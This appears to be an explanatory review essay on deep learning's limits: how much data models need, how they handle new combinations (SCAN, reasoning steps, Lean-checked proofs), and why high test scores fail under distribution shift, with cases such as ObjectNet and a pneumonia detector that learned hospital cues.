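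Patel's best argument is that models learn new skills slowly even after pre-training. If people learn quickly only because of what they already know, a model that has read most of the internet should also learn quickly. Yet companies still have to buy expert-written examples for each skill. During reinforcement learning, a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

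The essay argues that models do learn quickly within a prompt. A model can often use a new notation after one example and an unfamiliar programming library after reading its documentation. The same ability lets it understand "schmister". But this ability takes a lot of data to develop. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on up to 100 million words could not learn reliably from examples in a prompt, and they cite earlier work in which the necessary mechanism appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Learning within a prompt also doesn't change a model's weights, so the model has to read the same instructions again in the next conversation. For a skill that takes months of practice, developers still rely on further training.

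These arguments explain part of the gap, especially between an adult and an untrained network. They don't explain why a pretrained model needs so many examples to learn a new profession. Both sides accept that current methods are missing something, but they disagree about how much computation adding it would require. Byrnes has guessed that a better algorithm could train a human-level system on a single consumer graphics card. The essay predicts that most improvements in sample efficiency will require more computation.

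### Getting more from the same text

The simplest way to get more out of a limited collection of text is to train on it more than once. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text. With more passes the gains shrink, and eventually the model starts to memorise its training text.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how well a model could do with only 200 million tokens but unlimited computation. Under the usual training settings, enlarging the model or making more passes over the data eventually raised the error on new text. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. Four changes improved the results.

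1. They strengthened weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so that a weight stays large only if the examples keep supporting it. The best setting for their larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With a step size of 0.001, a weight that no example supports keeps about 90% of its size after 1,000 steps at the usual setting, and about 4% at the stronger one. With this change, and with the step size and number of passes retuned for each model, larger models did better again.

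2. They trained several models on the same text, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, and averaged their predictions. Such a group is called an ensemble. Three models of 300 million weights did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that each model learns some of the useful patterns and misses others, so the group covers more of them.

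3. They let each member of an ensemble overfit a little. More passes and weaker weight decay made individual members worse but large ensembles better, presumably because the members' mistakes differed more and cancelled out.

4. They used distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the outputs of existing ones. A single model with 300 million weights kept 83% of the benefit of an ensemble eight times its size. This matters in practice because every answer from an ensemble of eight costs eight times as much computation.

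Kim and colleagues estimate that combining larger models with larger ensembles could match the best result of the usual method with 5.17 times less data, a figure extrapolated to infinitely many infinitely large models. They also found a saving without extrapolating. When they gave a pre-trained model further training on mathematical text, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens did better than the standard method with 73 billion.

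These methods depend on choosing the settings well. In October 2026 Baron and colleagues published formulas for adjusting them, fitted to 110 combinations of model size, data and number of passes. According to their formula, doubling the number of passes calls for about 1.6 times as much weight decay, and doubling the data calls for a little over half as much. On 100 million tokens, the formulas and ensembles together lowered the loss from 3.35 to just under 3.20. This reduced perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to choose between, by 14%, from 28.5 to 24.5. The formulas worked for runs with up to 12 times as much computation as those used to fit them, though all of these runs were tiny by commercial standards.

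Other methods make smaller differences. Xu and colleagues estimate that their method of hiding some of the input words, combined with strong weight decay, is worth about 1.3 times as much text. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a 2025 method, finds related documents in a collection, trains a model to write one from the other, and adds the model's new documents to the training text. On question-answering tests, it gave up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have brought. It does not use a stronger language model to write the new text, so its result is better evidence of a real gain in efficiency than the results of the BabyLM entries that used one.

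*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) changed the network instead. Extra layers normally add both computation and weights, and with little data the extra weights make overfitting worse. A recursive transformer runs the same layer repeatedly, so it can do more computation with almost no extra weights. Trained on 10 million words, a version that repeated its layer 16 times averaged 46.2% on three language tests, compared with 45.1% for the best ordinary transformer. More repetitions made it slightly worse, because the network became harder to train. With 100 million words, a recursive network with 404 million weights had a higher average than an ordinary one with 1.22 billion, but took much more computation. The improvement is small, and it reduces the data a network needs by far less than the factor that separates networks from people.

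The gains from these methods overlap, so they can't simply be multiplied. Kim and colleagues' factor of five already includes the benefit of larger models, and hiding words and strengthening weight decay both work by discouraging memorisation. Even a tenfold saving would leave the largest models using thousands of times as much text as a person does.

### Learning from imagined experience

A person can think through the consequences of an action without trying it. Some game-playing systems do something similar with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The system can practise on the model's predictions, which takes computation, without playing the actual game any further.

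The strongest results that the LessWrong essay cites come from two such systems. Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned to predict the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, then practised entirely within those predictions. Obtaining diamonds in the game takes thousands of correct actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first system to do it without playing the real game during training. It did much better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data. To learn most of what the players' actions did, it needed recordings of their keyboard and mouse for only 100 of the 2,500 hours. The rest could be plain video, which is much easier to collect.

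EfficientZero V2, from 2024, learned each of 26 Atari games from about two hours of play. Its median score was 1.29 and its average was 2.43, on a scale where 1 is a human player's score. The average is higher because the system was far better than people at a few games. It beat the human score in 15 of the 26. It scored 62,000 in Asterix, a fast game with frequent rewards, where the human score was 8,500. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare and the player has to search for clues, it scored 100, compared with about 70,000 for a person.

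This pattern fits Dubey and colleagues' experiment. Practising on predictions makes better use of each reward, but it doesn't supply the knowledge that a clue is worth looking for, which people have before they start. In 2021 Pedro Tsividis and colleagues built concepts of objects, physics, other agents and goals into a program, and it learned simple Atari-style games about as quickly as people do. This result supports the view that prior knowledge explains much of the human advantage in games, though the program was not a deep network and had not learned the concepts itself.

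Byrnes doubts that imagined practice should be left out when counting how much data a network needs. DeepMind's AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself. Byrnes argues that this number would still matter in a comparison with people even if AlphaZero had learned the rules from 100 real games and imagined the rest. Someone who plays chess in their head is using time they could have spent observing the world, and nobody has time to imagine 40 million games. Imagined practice is a real solution for an engineer with little data and plenty of computers, but leaving it out of the count hides part of the difference from a scientist asking whether networks learn as people do.

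There is also no equivalent yet for most of what language models do. Developers have used models to simulate patients or customers for training, but nobody has demonstrated a world model broad enough to practise law or run a company in.

### Does the gap matter?

The gap matters more because the supply of text is limited. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that the largest training sets would match this supply between 2026 and 2032. Baron and colleagues cite the 2026 date, and Patel's figure for current models suggests that it was about right.

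Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows by 3% a year, while the computation used for pre-training has grown fourfold each year. Under the Chinchilla rule, fourfold growth in computation requires twice as much text every year. After five years, developers following the rule would need 32 times as much text, but the web would have only 16% more. This is why methods that were mainly of academic interest in 2023, such as repetition and ensembles, now matter to companies that train large models. Private documents, video and synthetic text can postpone the shortage, but they do not make models learn more from each example.

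For many jobs, a model's inefficient learning may not matter commercially. A company can afford to have a model learn programming from every public program on the internet, far more than a person could read, because it pays for the training once and can then run as many copies as it likes. If training cost $1 billion and the model handled 100 billion conversations, training would add one cent to the cost of each. Patel therefore expects models to take on common tasks no matter how inefficiently they learn them. The LessWrong essay reaches the same conclusion even for a model that permanently needs 100 times as much data as a person.

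The calculation changes when examples are scarce or the training cost is spread over few uses. A language with only a few million written words can't supply a trillion tokens. A worker who has to learn a new company's unwritten habits within a week produces too little data to retrain a model, and what the model learns may not be useful to anyone else. Robotics is an intermediate case. Patel points out that a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, but robots still can't do complex, open-ended work after millions of hours of demonstrations. Patel also expects demand for human software engineers to be higher in 2028 than in 2026, partly because much of their work involves problems unlike those in the training data.

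According to Patel, the leading AI companies plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. BabyLM has already tested this idea on a small scale. The top entry in its 10-million-word track on 8 September 2026 came from Qiushi Engine, an autonomous research system built at Zhejiang University. The system reviewed the literature, designed and ran experiments, and used the findings to improve its next model. Yang and colleagues report an overall score of 42.25 for that model, up from 42.02 for its predecessor. The best entry from any other team scored 41.80. An automated system can therefore already compete with human researchers on this problem, but so far it has found only small improvements like theirs, and nothing that lets a network learn from as little text as a child does.

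## Can learned representations handle new combinations and reasoning?

Networks can handle combinations absent from their training data if each part appeared there with enough other parts and the parts combine in a regular way. They often fail when a part is rare or the new case is longer than any training example. Writing out intermediate steps removes some of these limits, and in 2026 models that work this way proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades.

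### Eleven numbers or 1,024

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that distributed representations let a network generalise to new combinations of features, and that n on-or-off features have 2ⁿ combinations. *Progress in Deep Learning Theory*, a set of lecture slides from later in 2015, attributes this generalisation to the network's ability to discover each feature without seeing the exponentially many configurations of the others.

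Suppose the rent of a flat depends on ten yes-or-no features, such as having a balcony or a lift, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of flat. If each feature adds a fixed amount regardless of the others, the rent is a base price plus a surcharge for each feature the flat has. A learner can work out these 11 numbers from one flat with none of the features and ten flats with one feature each. If the plain flat costs 800, the one with a balcony 850 and the one with a lift 830, a flat with both costs 880. The learner can price all 1,013 kinds it has not seen in the same way.

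Real features interact. For example, a lift is worth more on the top floor than on the ground floor. An adjustment for every pair of features adds 45 numbers, for a total of 56, and an adjustment for every group of three adds another 120. If every combination can have its own price, the learner needs 1,024 numbers, so there is no longer any saving.

A stairwell light with ten switches, each of which reverses it, is an extreme case, equivalent to the XOR problem with ten inputs instead of two. The light is off when all the switches are down. Flipping any one switch up turns it on, but flipping two up leaves it off, so a learner that adds up the switches' separate contributions gets it wrong. More examples don't help this learner, because the position of any one switch doesn't help predict whether the light is on. Over all 1,024 settings, each switch is up in exactly half of the cases where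 the light is on and half of those where it is off.

The review limited its claim to data with "an appropriate componential structure". The rent example roughly meets this condition, but the light example does not, at least for a learner that adds up the effects of the switches. Whether a network gets unseen combinations right depends on how the features combine to determine the answer.

### Testing networks on new commands

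In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were poor models of the mind. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", they observed, but a network might learn one without the other. Adding up the three words' vectors can't solve this, because the sum is the same for both sentences. The network needs one vector for John as lover and another for John as beloved. With 1,000 names, 2,000 such vectors are enough to represent about a million sentences. But if the network was trained on a name only as lover, it has no vector for that name as beloved.

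Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced a test of this problem called SCAN. A network reads a command and writes out the actions, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP repeated four times. A small grammar generates 20,910 commands from 13 words. Lake and Baroni trained 180 recurrent network designs and divided the commands into training and test sets in three ways.

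- **Random split.** The networks trained on 80% of the commands. The best one got 99.8% of the rest right, and another design reached about 93% after seeing only 4% of the commands.
- **Length.** The networks trained on commands that take up to 22 actions and then had to carry out commands that take 24 to 48. The best score was 20.8%. It rose to 60.2% when the researchers stopped the network from ending its answer too early.
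- **New verb.** The training set contained "jump" only by itself, but used "walk", "run" and "look" in every construction. The best network got 1.2% of commands such as "jump twice" right.

When Lake and Baroni held back "turn left" instead of "jump", the best network scored 90.3%. The action LTURN also appears in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so many training sequences contained it, whereas in the "jump" test only one contained JUMP.

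The networks' representations help explain the failure. On a similarity scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way, "run" scored 0.73 with "look", but "jump" scored only 0.15 with its closest command, "run". Words such as "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" get similar vectors because they appear in similar contexts, so this mechanism helps little with a word that appeared in only one context during training.

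One network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter command "jump right and turn left", which suggests the kind of fractured representation that Kumar and colleagues described.

The new-verb test is arguably unfair, since nothing in the training data shows that "jump" behaves like "walk". *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni had partly anticipated this objection by adding a few longer "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands rose to 38.3% with 8 such examples, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. The networks could learn to use the new verb, but only gradually, whereas a person who knows what "twice" means needs no examples of "jump twice". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Lake and Baroni's group then tested new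 arrangements of familiar words and again concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally.

### Practice at combining

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, reported that an ordinary transformer could pass the new-verb test after a different kind of training. They gave it a long series of small tasks in which the meanings of the words kept changing, so "walk" might mean JUMP in one task and LOOK in the next. Memorising the meaning of a word was therefore useless, and the network had to learn to work out meanings from the examples in each task and combine them. Training a network to learn new tasks is called meta-learning.

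| SCAN test | Best recurrent network, 2017 | Transformer, ordinary training | Transformer, meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 99.8% | 100% | 99.98% |
| New verb "jump" | 1.2% | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| Longer sequences | 20.8% | – | 0% |

Lake and Baroni also compared a network with people. Twenty-five volunteers learned a made-up language in which, for example, "dax" meant a red circle and "dax fep" meant three red circles. After 14 examples, they interpreted new phrases correctly 80.7% of the time. A transformer with only 1.4 million weights, trained on 100,000 tasks with randomly generated grammars, scored 82.4% on the same phrases. The two figures are close partly because Lake and Baroni mixed human-like mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people made them. But the network had not been trained on this grammar, and the best-trained version made no mistakes when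 it always gave its most likely answer.

This is good evidence against the claim that a standard network can't be systematic. It is weaker evidence that networks become systematic by themselves, because the researchers designed the practice to produce this skill. The network also failed every command in the length test and every sentence with an unfamiliar, more complex structure in a second benchmark. Lake and Baroni concluded that meta-learning works when a new task resembles the practice tasks, even if the individual phrases are new. The network therefore still needs suitable training data, in the form of practice tasks similar to the new one.

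### More data or more varied data?

Language models learn from far more varied text than SCAN provides, so scale might be enough for them to handle new combinations. Two papers from July 2025 seem to disagree. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) found that larger networks and more training tasks were enough. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) found that more data barely helped.

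Redhardt and colleagues built artificial tasks from interchangeable modules. In one set-up, each task combined up to three of 16 modules, and a plain network almost perfectly carried out combinations that were missing from its training, whether the researchers described the task in words, in numbers or through examples. The number of tasks needed for training grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks. The researchers also proved that a network can carry out all such tasks with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, but not that gradient descent will find the right weights.

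The training tasks had to include every module, and no group of modules could appear only with each other. If modules 1 to 8 never occurred together with modules 9 to 16, more than one rule would fit all the training data, and the network could not identify the correct one. Modules that appeared only rarely also caused errors, much as "jump" did in SCAN.

Uselis and colleagues trained ConvNets to recognise two properties of an image, such as colour and shape, and tested them on unseen pairs. When each property had three values and each value appeared in only one training pair, accuracy remained 60 to 80 percentage points lower on unseen pairs than on familiar ones, even with four times as many training images. No learner could have done well from those images alone, because if everything red is square, nothing in the images shows whether "red" refers to the colour or the shape. Training on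 two pairs per value removed this ambiguity, but accuracy on unseen pairs still fell sharply. It exceeded 90% on most data sets only when training covered more than three-quarters of the possible pairs.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, because Redhardt and colleagues added new combinations, which helped, while Uselis and colleagues added more images of the same combinations, which did not. The ConvNets probably needed such wide coverage partly because they had to discover colour and shape in the pixels, whereas the other networks received a complete description of each task.

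When the ConvNets did generalise well, their representations had become additive. The vector for a blue square was close to a vector for "blue" plus a vector for "square". In the ideal case, this means that

blue square = blue circle + red square − red circle,

so the network can work out the fourth vector from the other three. Uselis and colleagues proved that if representations are perfectly additive, two training pairs for each value are enough. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 pairs would determine the other 80.

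Large pre-trained models have only part of this structure. Using two pairs per value, Uselis and colleagues could identify at least one property with more than 90% accuracy in every data set, but no model was perfect. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape. Even in a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web, most adjective-noun pairings, such as "melted apple", are rare or missing.

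Nobody has a complete list of the modules for real text and images, so nobody can check whether a training set covers them. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) still called it an open question whether neural networks can generalise compositionally.

### Reasoning one written step at a time

The stairwell light becomes easy for a learner that is allowed to write down each step. It starts with "off" and goes through the switches one at a time. If a switch is down, it copies the last word, and if the switch is up, it writes the opposite. It only has to learn four cases (the light is on or off and the switch is up or down), and the same four work for ten switches or a thousand, including combinations it has never seen.

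Writing out intermediate results helps a transformer because its fixed number of layers limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before it produces a token. Each result it writes becomes part of its input, so the next token can build on it. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put eight worked solutions in a prompt so that a large language model would write out its reasoning. The model's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 18% to 57%.

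How a model divides a problem into steps also matters. The same year, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google had a model break a SCAN command into shorter commands and then solve them in order, using each answer in the next. With 14 examples in the prompt, it got at least 99% of the length test right, compared with 16% for ordinary step-by-step prompting. The model had been trained on a great deal of text and code, so the comparison with Lake and Baroni's small networks is unequal. Still, it passed a test that even meta-learning had failed, without any change to its weights.

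Today's reasoning models don't need worked solutions in the prompt. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which reinforces behavior that led to correct answers, such as trying a second method or rechecking earlier steps for mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) contrasts this with earlier remedies for SCAN-like failures, most of which trained networks to predict individual tokens. Judged token by token, a wrong answer with one mistake in a sequence of 24 actions would still score well because the other 23 tokens are correct.

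Researchers disagree about whether this training creates new reasoning ability. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after it. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved at least as many problems when given hundreds of attempts. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises its success rate to 80% is therefore very useful, but it doesn't make a new problem solvable.

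Lifan Yuan and colleagues found a clearer gain the same year. They taught a model invented operations on text, then used reinforcement learning to train it on pairs of operations, one applied to the result of the other. The model then solved new pairs and longer chains. Ordinary next-token training on the same material did not have this effect. Together, the two results suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has, but that many common training problems don't require new combinations.

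### Proofs that a program can check

In September 2026 Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in a 129-page paper in 1995. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its model Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. A community of mathematicians had been working on the same formalization since 2024.

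The proof is in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean has a small core program that accepts a line only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It might accept "a = c" after "a = b" and "b = c", but not after "a = b" alone. This matters for long arguments because a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. With a checker, the model can find the faulty step and try again.

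Unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, which already had a proof for Claude to translate, the problem that Anthropic and OpenAI solved on 23 November had no existing proof. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from a square table. For a 2-by-2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The two formulas differ only in their signs for larger tables too. In an example from *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026), the table with rows 1, 2, 3; 4, 5, 6; and 7, 8, 9 has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

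A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 quintillion products to add up. The determinant has a shortcut that takes a few thousand steps, because the minus signs let most of the terms cancel. The permanent has no known shortcut of this kind, and with every known method the number of additions and multiplications grows exponentially with the size of the table (Naru News, *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?*, 2026). Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP, is that no efficient method of this kind exists.

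Claude's proof that VP ≠ VNP fills 70 pages and comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean. According to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026), no mathematician had checked the proof when Anthropic released it, so the assurance that its steps were sound came from Lean. OpenAI's model reached the same result by a different route, with 440,000 lines, and the two releases were 3 hours and 47 minutes apart, according to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). For more than 40 years, nobody could show that the permanent of an m-by-m table needs more than roughly m² log m operations. In 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026), Cambridge computer scientist Tom Gur said the advance went far beyond mathematicians' existing techniques. The result does not settle the more famous question of whether P equals NP, because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply.

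These proofs are the strongest evidence in this section that networks can handle new combinations. Every step in a Lean proof follows a known rule, but no training text contained the whole argument, and people had failed for 47 years to find a proof. This is hard to reconcile with the view that networks can only rearrange phrases they have seen.

Proof checkers are also useful outside mathematics. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

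A checker can't verify that someone has stated the right theorem. For example, any claim about all whole numbers strictly between 2 and 3 is trivially true because there are none, so Lean would accept a proof of it. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research results that AI has translated into Lean, warns that people still need to check that each formal statement matches the original. For software, someone has to define "secure" before a model can prove that a program is secure. Most questions have no such checker (see "How reliable are today's general-purpose models?").

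### Did vectors replace symbols?

The review ended by predicting that major progress in AI would come from systems that combine representation learning with complex reasoning, and this has come true. It also said that new methods were needed to "replace rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions by operations on large vectors". This claim is harder to judge, because systems now use operations on vectors to produce symbolic expressions, which a rule-based program then checks.

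Supporters of neuro-symbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit symbols and rules, see this as support for their view. Lean's core is exactly the kind of program that, according to the review, vectors would replace. Gary Marcus argued in 2025 that the best reasoning models had improved partly because they could write and run ordinary computer code. Building more structure into networks had also helped in small experiments. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports much better results on SCAN from a network that handled syntax and semantics separately.

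Symbols also keep small errors from building up. Suppose a network working through the stairwell switches calculates 0.97 where the right value is 1. If it passes 0.97 to the next step, the error can grow over a thousand switches, but writing "on" instead lets the next step start from an exact value.

Connectionists reply that the symbols serve as notes and the thinking happens in the vectors. People also use paper and calculators, but we don't conclude from this that their brains run on rules of algebra. The proof checker Lean can reject bad steps but can't suggest which ones to try. If each step in a proof offers 100 possibilities, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of 50 steps, and choosing among them is the hard part. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with systems that relied on formal languages such as Lean. A year later its model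 and one from OpenAI each reached gold-medal standard without a formal checker, solving five of the six problems in ordinary language.

Experiments on the inner workings of a model partly support this reply. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active and led to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". It had combined two facts without writing down the intermediate one. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the sum on one path and computed its last digit on another. When asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The written steps are therefore not always an accurate record of the calculation, although the model still needs them as memory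 on long problems.

The second prediction, as worded, was half right. Operations on vectors have replaced hand-written rules for deciding what to try next, a task that older symbolic systems did badly. But symbols are still used to store exact intermediate results, and rules are still used to check them.

In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta trained a small language model to reason in vectors, feeding its last vector back into itself as the next input instead of turning it into a word. The model scored 97% on logic puzzles that require planning, compared with 77.5% when it reasoned in words, apparently because one vector can represent several possible next steps at once. On school mathematics problems it scored 34%, compared with 43% when it reasoned in words.

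## Why do networks with high test scores fail when their inputs change?

A test set usually comes from the same source as the training data, so a high score predicts only how well a network will do on more data from that source. A network that scores well on one hospital's X-rays, for example, may do poorly on another's. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote in 2015 that deep networks can be "insensitive to large irrelevant variations", and gave background, pose and lighting as examples. Later experiments that varied background, pose and lighting found networks far more sensitive to them than their test scores suggested.

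### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

By 2019 researchers had been tuning models on the same ImageNet test images for almost ten years, and the models might have adapted to them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) therefore built a new test set of 10,000 images for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr, the original source, in about the same years as the old ones, and had Mechanical Turk workers check them under the original instructions. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% on the old images to 72.2% on the new ones, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

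Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy dropped because the new images were a little harder. The drop was too large to be chance, since the random error with 10,000 images is only about one percentage point. Repeated tuning on the old test doesn't explain it either. If later models owed their higher scores to such tuning, their lead over earlier models should have shrunk on the new test, but it grew slightly and the ranking hardly changed. A model's new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a 10-point lead became an 11-point lead.

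Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) worked out why in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the difficulty of the two sets using each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed a given category. But they had asked only about ten workers per image, so some images had a high selection frequency by luck. Similarly, if someone flips many fair coins ten times each and picks out those that came up heads every time, these coins will match two-headed coins so far, but will land on heads only about half the time from then on.

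Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers and found an average selection frequency of 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

The rebuilt test is therefore weaker evidence of failure than it first appeared, but it is good evidence that models keep their ranking on new images from the same source. It also shows how much accuracy depends on how people select test images. When Recht and colleagues kept only their easiest candidate images, the scores almost exactly matched the originals.

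### Household objects in unusual places

People mostly post photographs on Flickr to share them, so the chairs in them tend to be upright and in the usual rooms. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, removed these regularities by paying nearly 6,000 people to photograph objects in their own homes. Instructions on each person's phone specified a randomly chosen room, object orientation and camera angle. The collection has 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, of which 113 are also ImageNet categories.

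On the categories ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. A 152-layer ResNet got 29% right. Retraining its last layer on 64 ObjectNet pictures per category raised this only to 50%, so unfamiliarity with the pictures' style was at most part of the problem. In a preliminary test, seven people recognised about 95% of the objects.

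Barbu and colleagues reported that accuracy differed between the best and worst conditions by about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations, and 15 for camera angles. These gaps are probably too large, because they ranked the conditions separately for each kind of object and then averaged. With about 40 photographs of an object in each room, luck alone could put the best room around 10 points ahead of the worst. The ranking doesn't affect the overall drop in accuracy, which directly contradicts the review's examples, since Barbu and colleagues varied both background and pose.

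### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a ConvNet to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. They measured its AUC, the chance that it scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

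Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%). About 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia therefore came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of those without. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, would correctly order 73% of pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, and tie another 25%. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of about 0.86. Within a single hospital, where this ranking can't separate the X-rays, the network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

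Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two hospitals. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, but most other parts of the image also contained clues to the hospital.

This doesn't prove that the pneumonia detector used the same signs, so Zech and colleagues drew new training sets. They kept the pneumonia rate at 5% of all patients but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

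| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the detector did on X-rays from the two training hospitals, but it did no better on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia. Still, the pattern is hard to explain unless the detector had learned to use signs of which hospital an X-ray came from.

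*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) found a similar problem in networks that detect COVID-19. The networks were accurate on X-rays from sources they had trained on but poor on X-rays from other sources. Differences in the X-ray machines or in how patients stood may have caused this.

Testing at another hospital won't catch every problem of this kind. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a tube. A network that detects tubes could score well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who have no tube and most need a diagnosis.

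### Many rules fit the same data

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows how a network comes to rely on a shortcut, using a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: judging by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to judge by position, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing once the stars and moons could appear elsewhere.

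Nothing in the training pictures indicated that the answer should depend on shape. A ConvNet applies the same detectors at every position, and this inductive bias would have kept it from learning this particular shortcut. But ConvNets can learn other shortcuts. They have failed to recognise cows on beaches, and one network labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Texture can also be a shortcut, as the experiments with cat shapes covered in elephant skin showed.

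If two rules work equally well, a network tends to learn the simpler one. In 2020 Harshay Shah and colleagues made images by joining a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck, so that either half was enough to predict the label. After training, scrambling the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling the photographs made almost no difference. This tendency helps large networks to generalise, but it also leads them to learn a shortcut whenever the shortcut is simpler than the intended rule.

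Even networks with the same design and training data can learn different rules. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, which determines random choices such as the starting weights. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger ConvNet that Google had pre-trained on 300 million images. They tested the copies on ObjectNet and on distorted versions of the ImageNet test images. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

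| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

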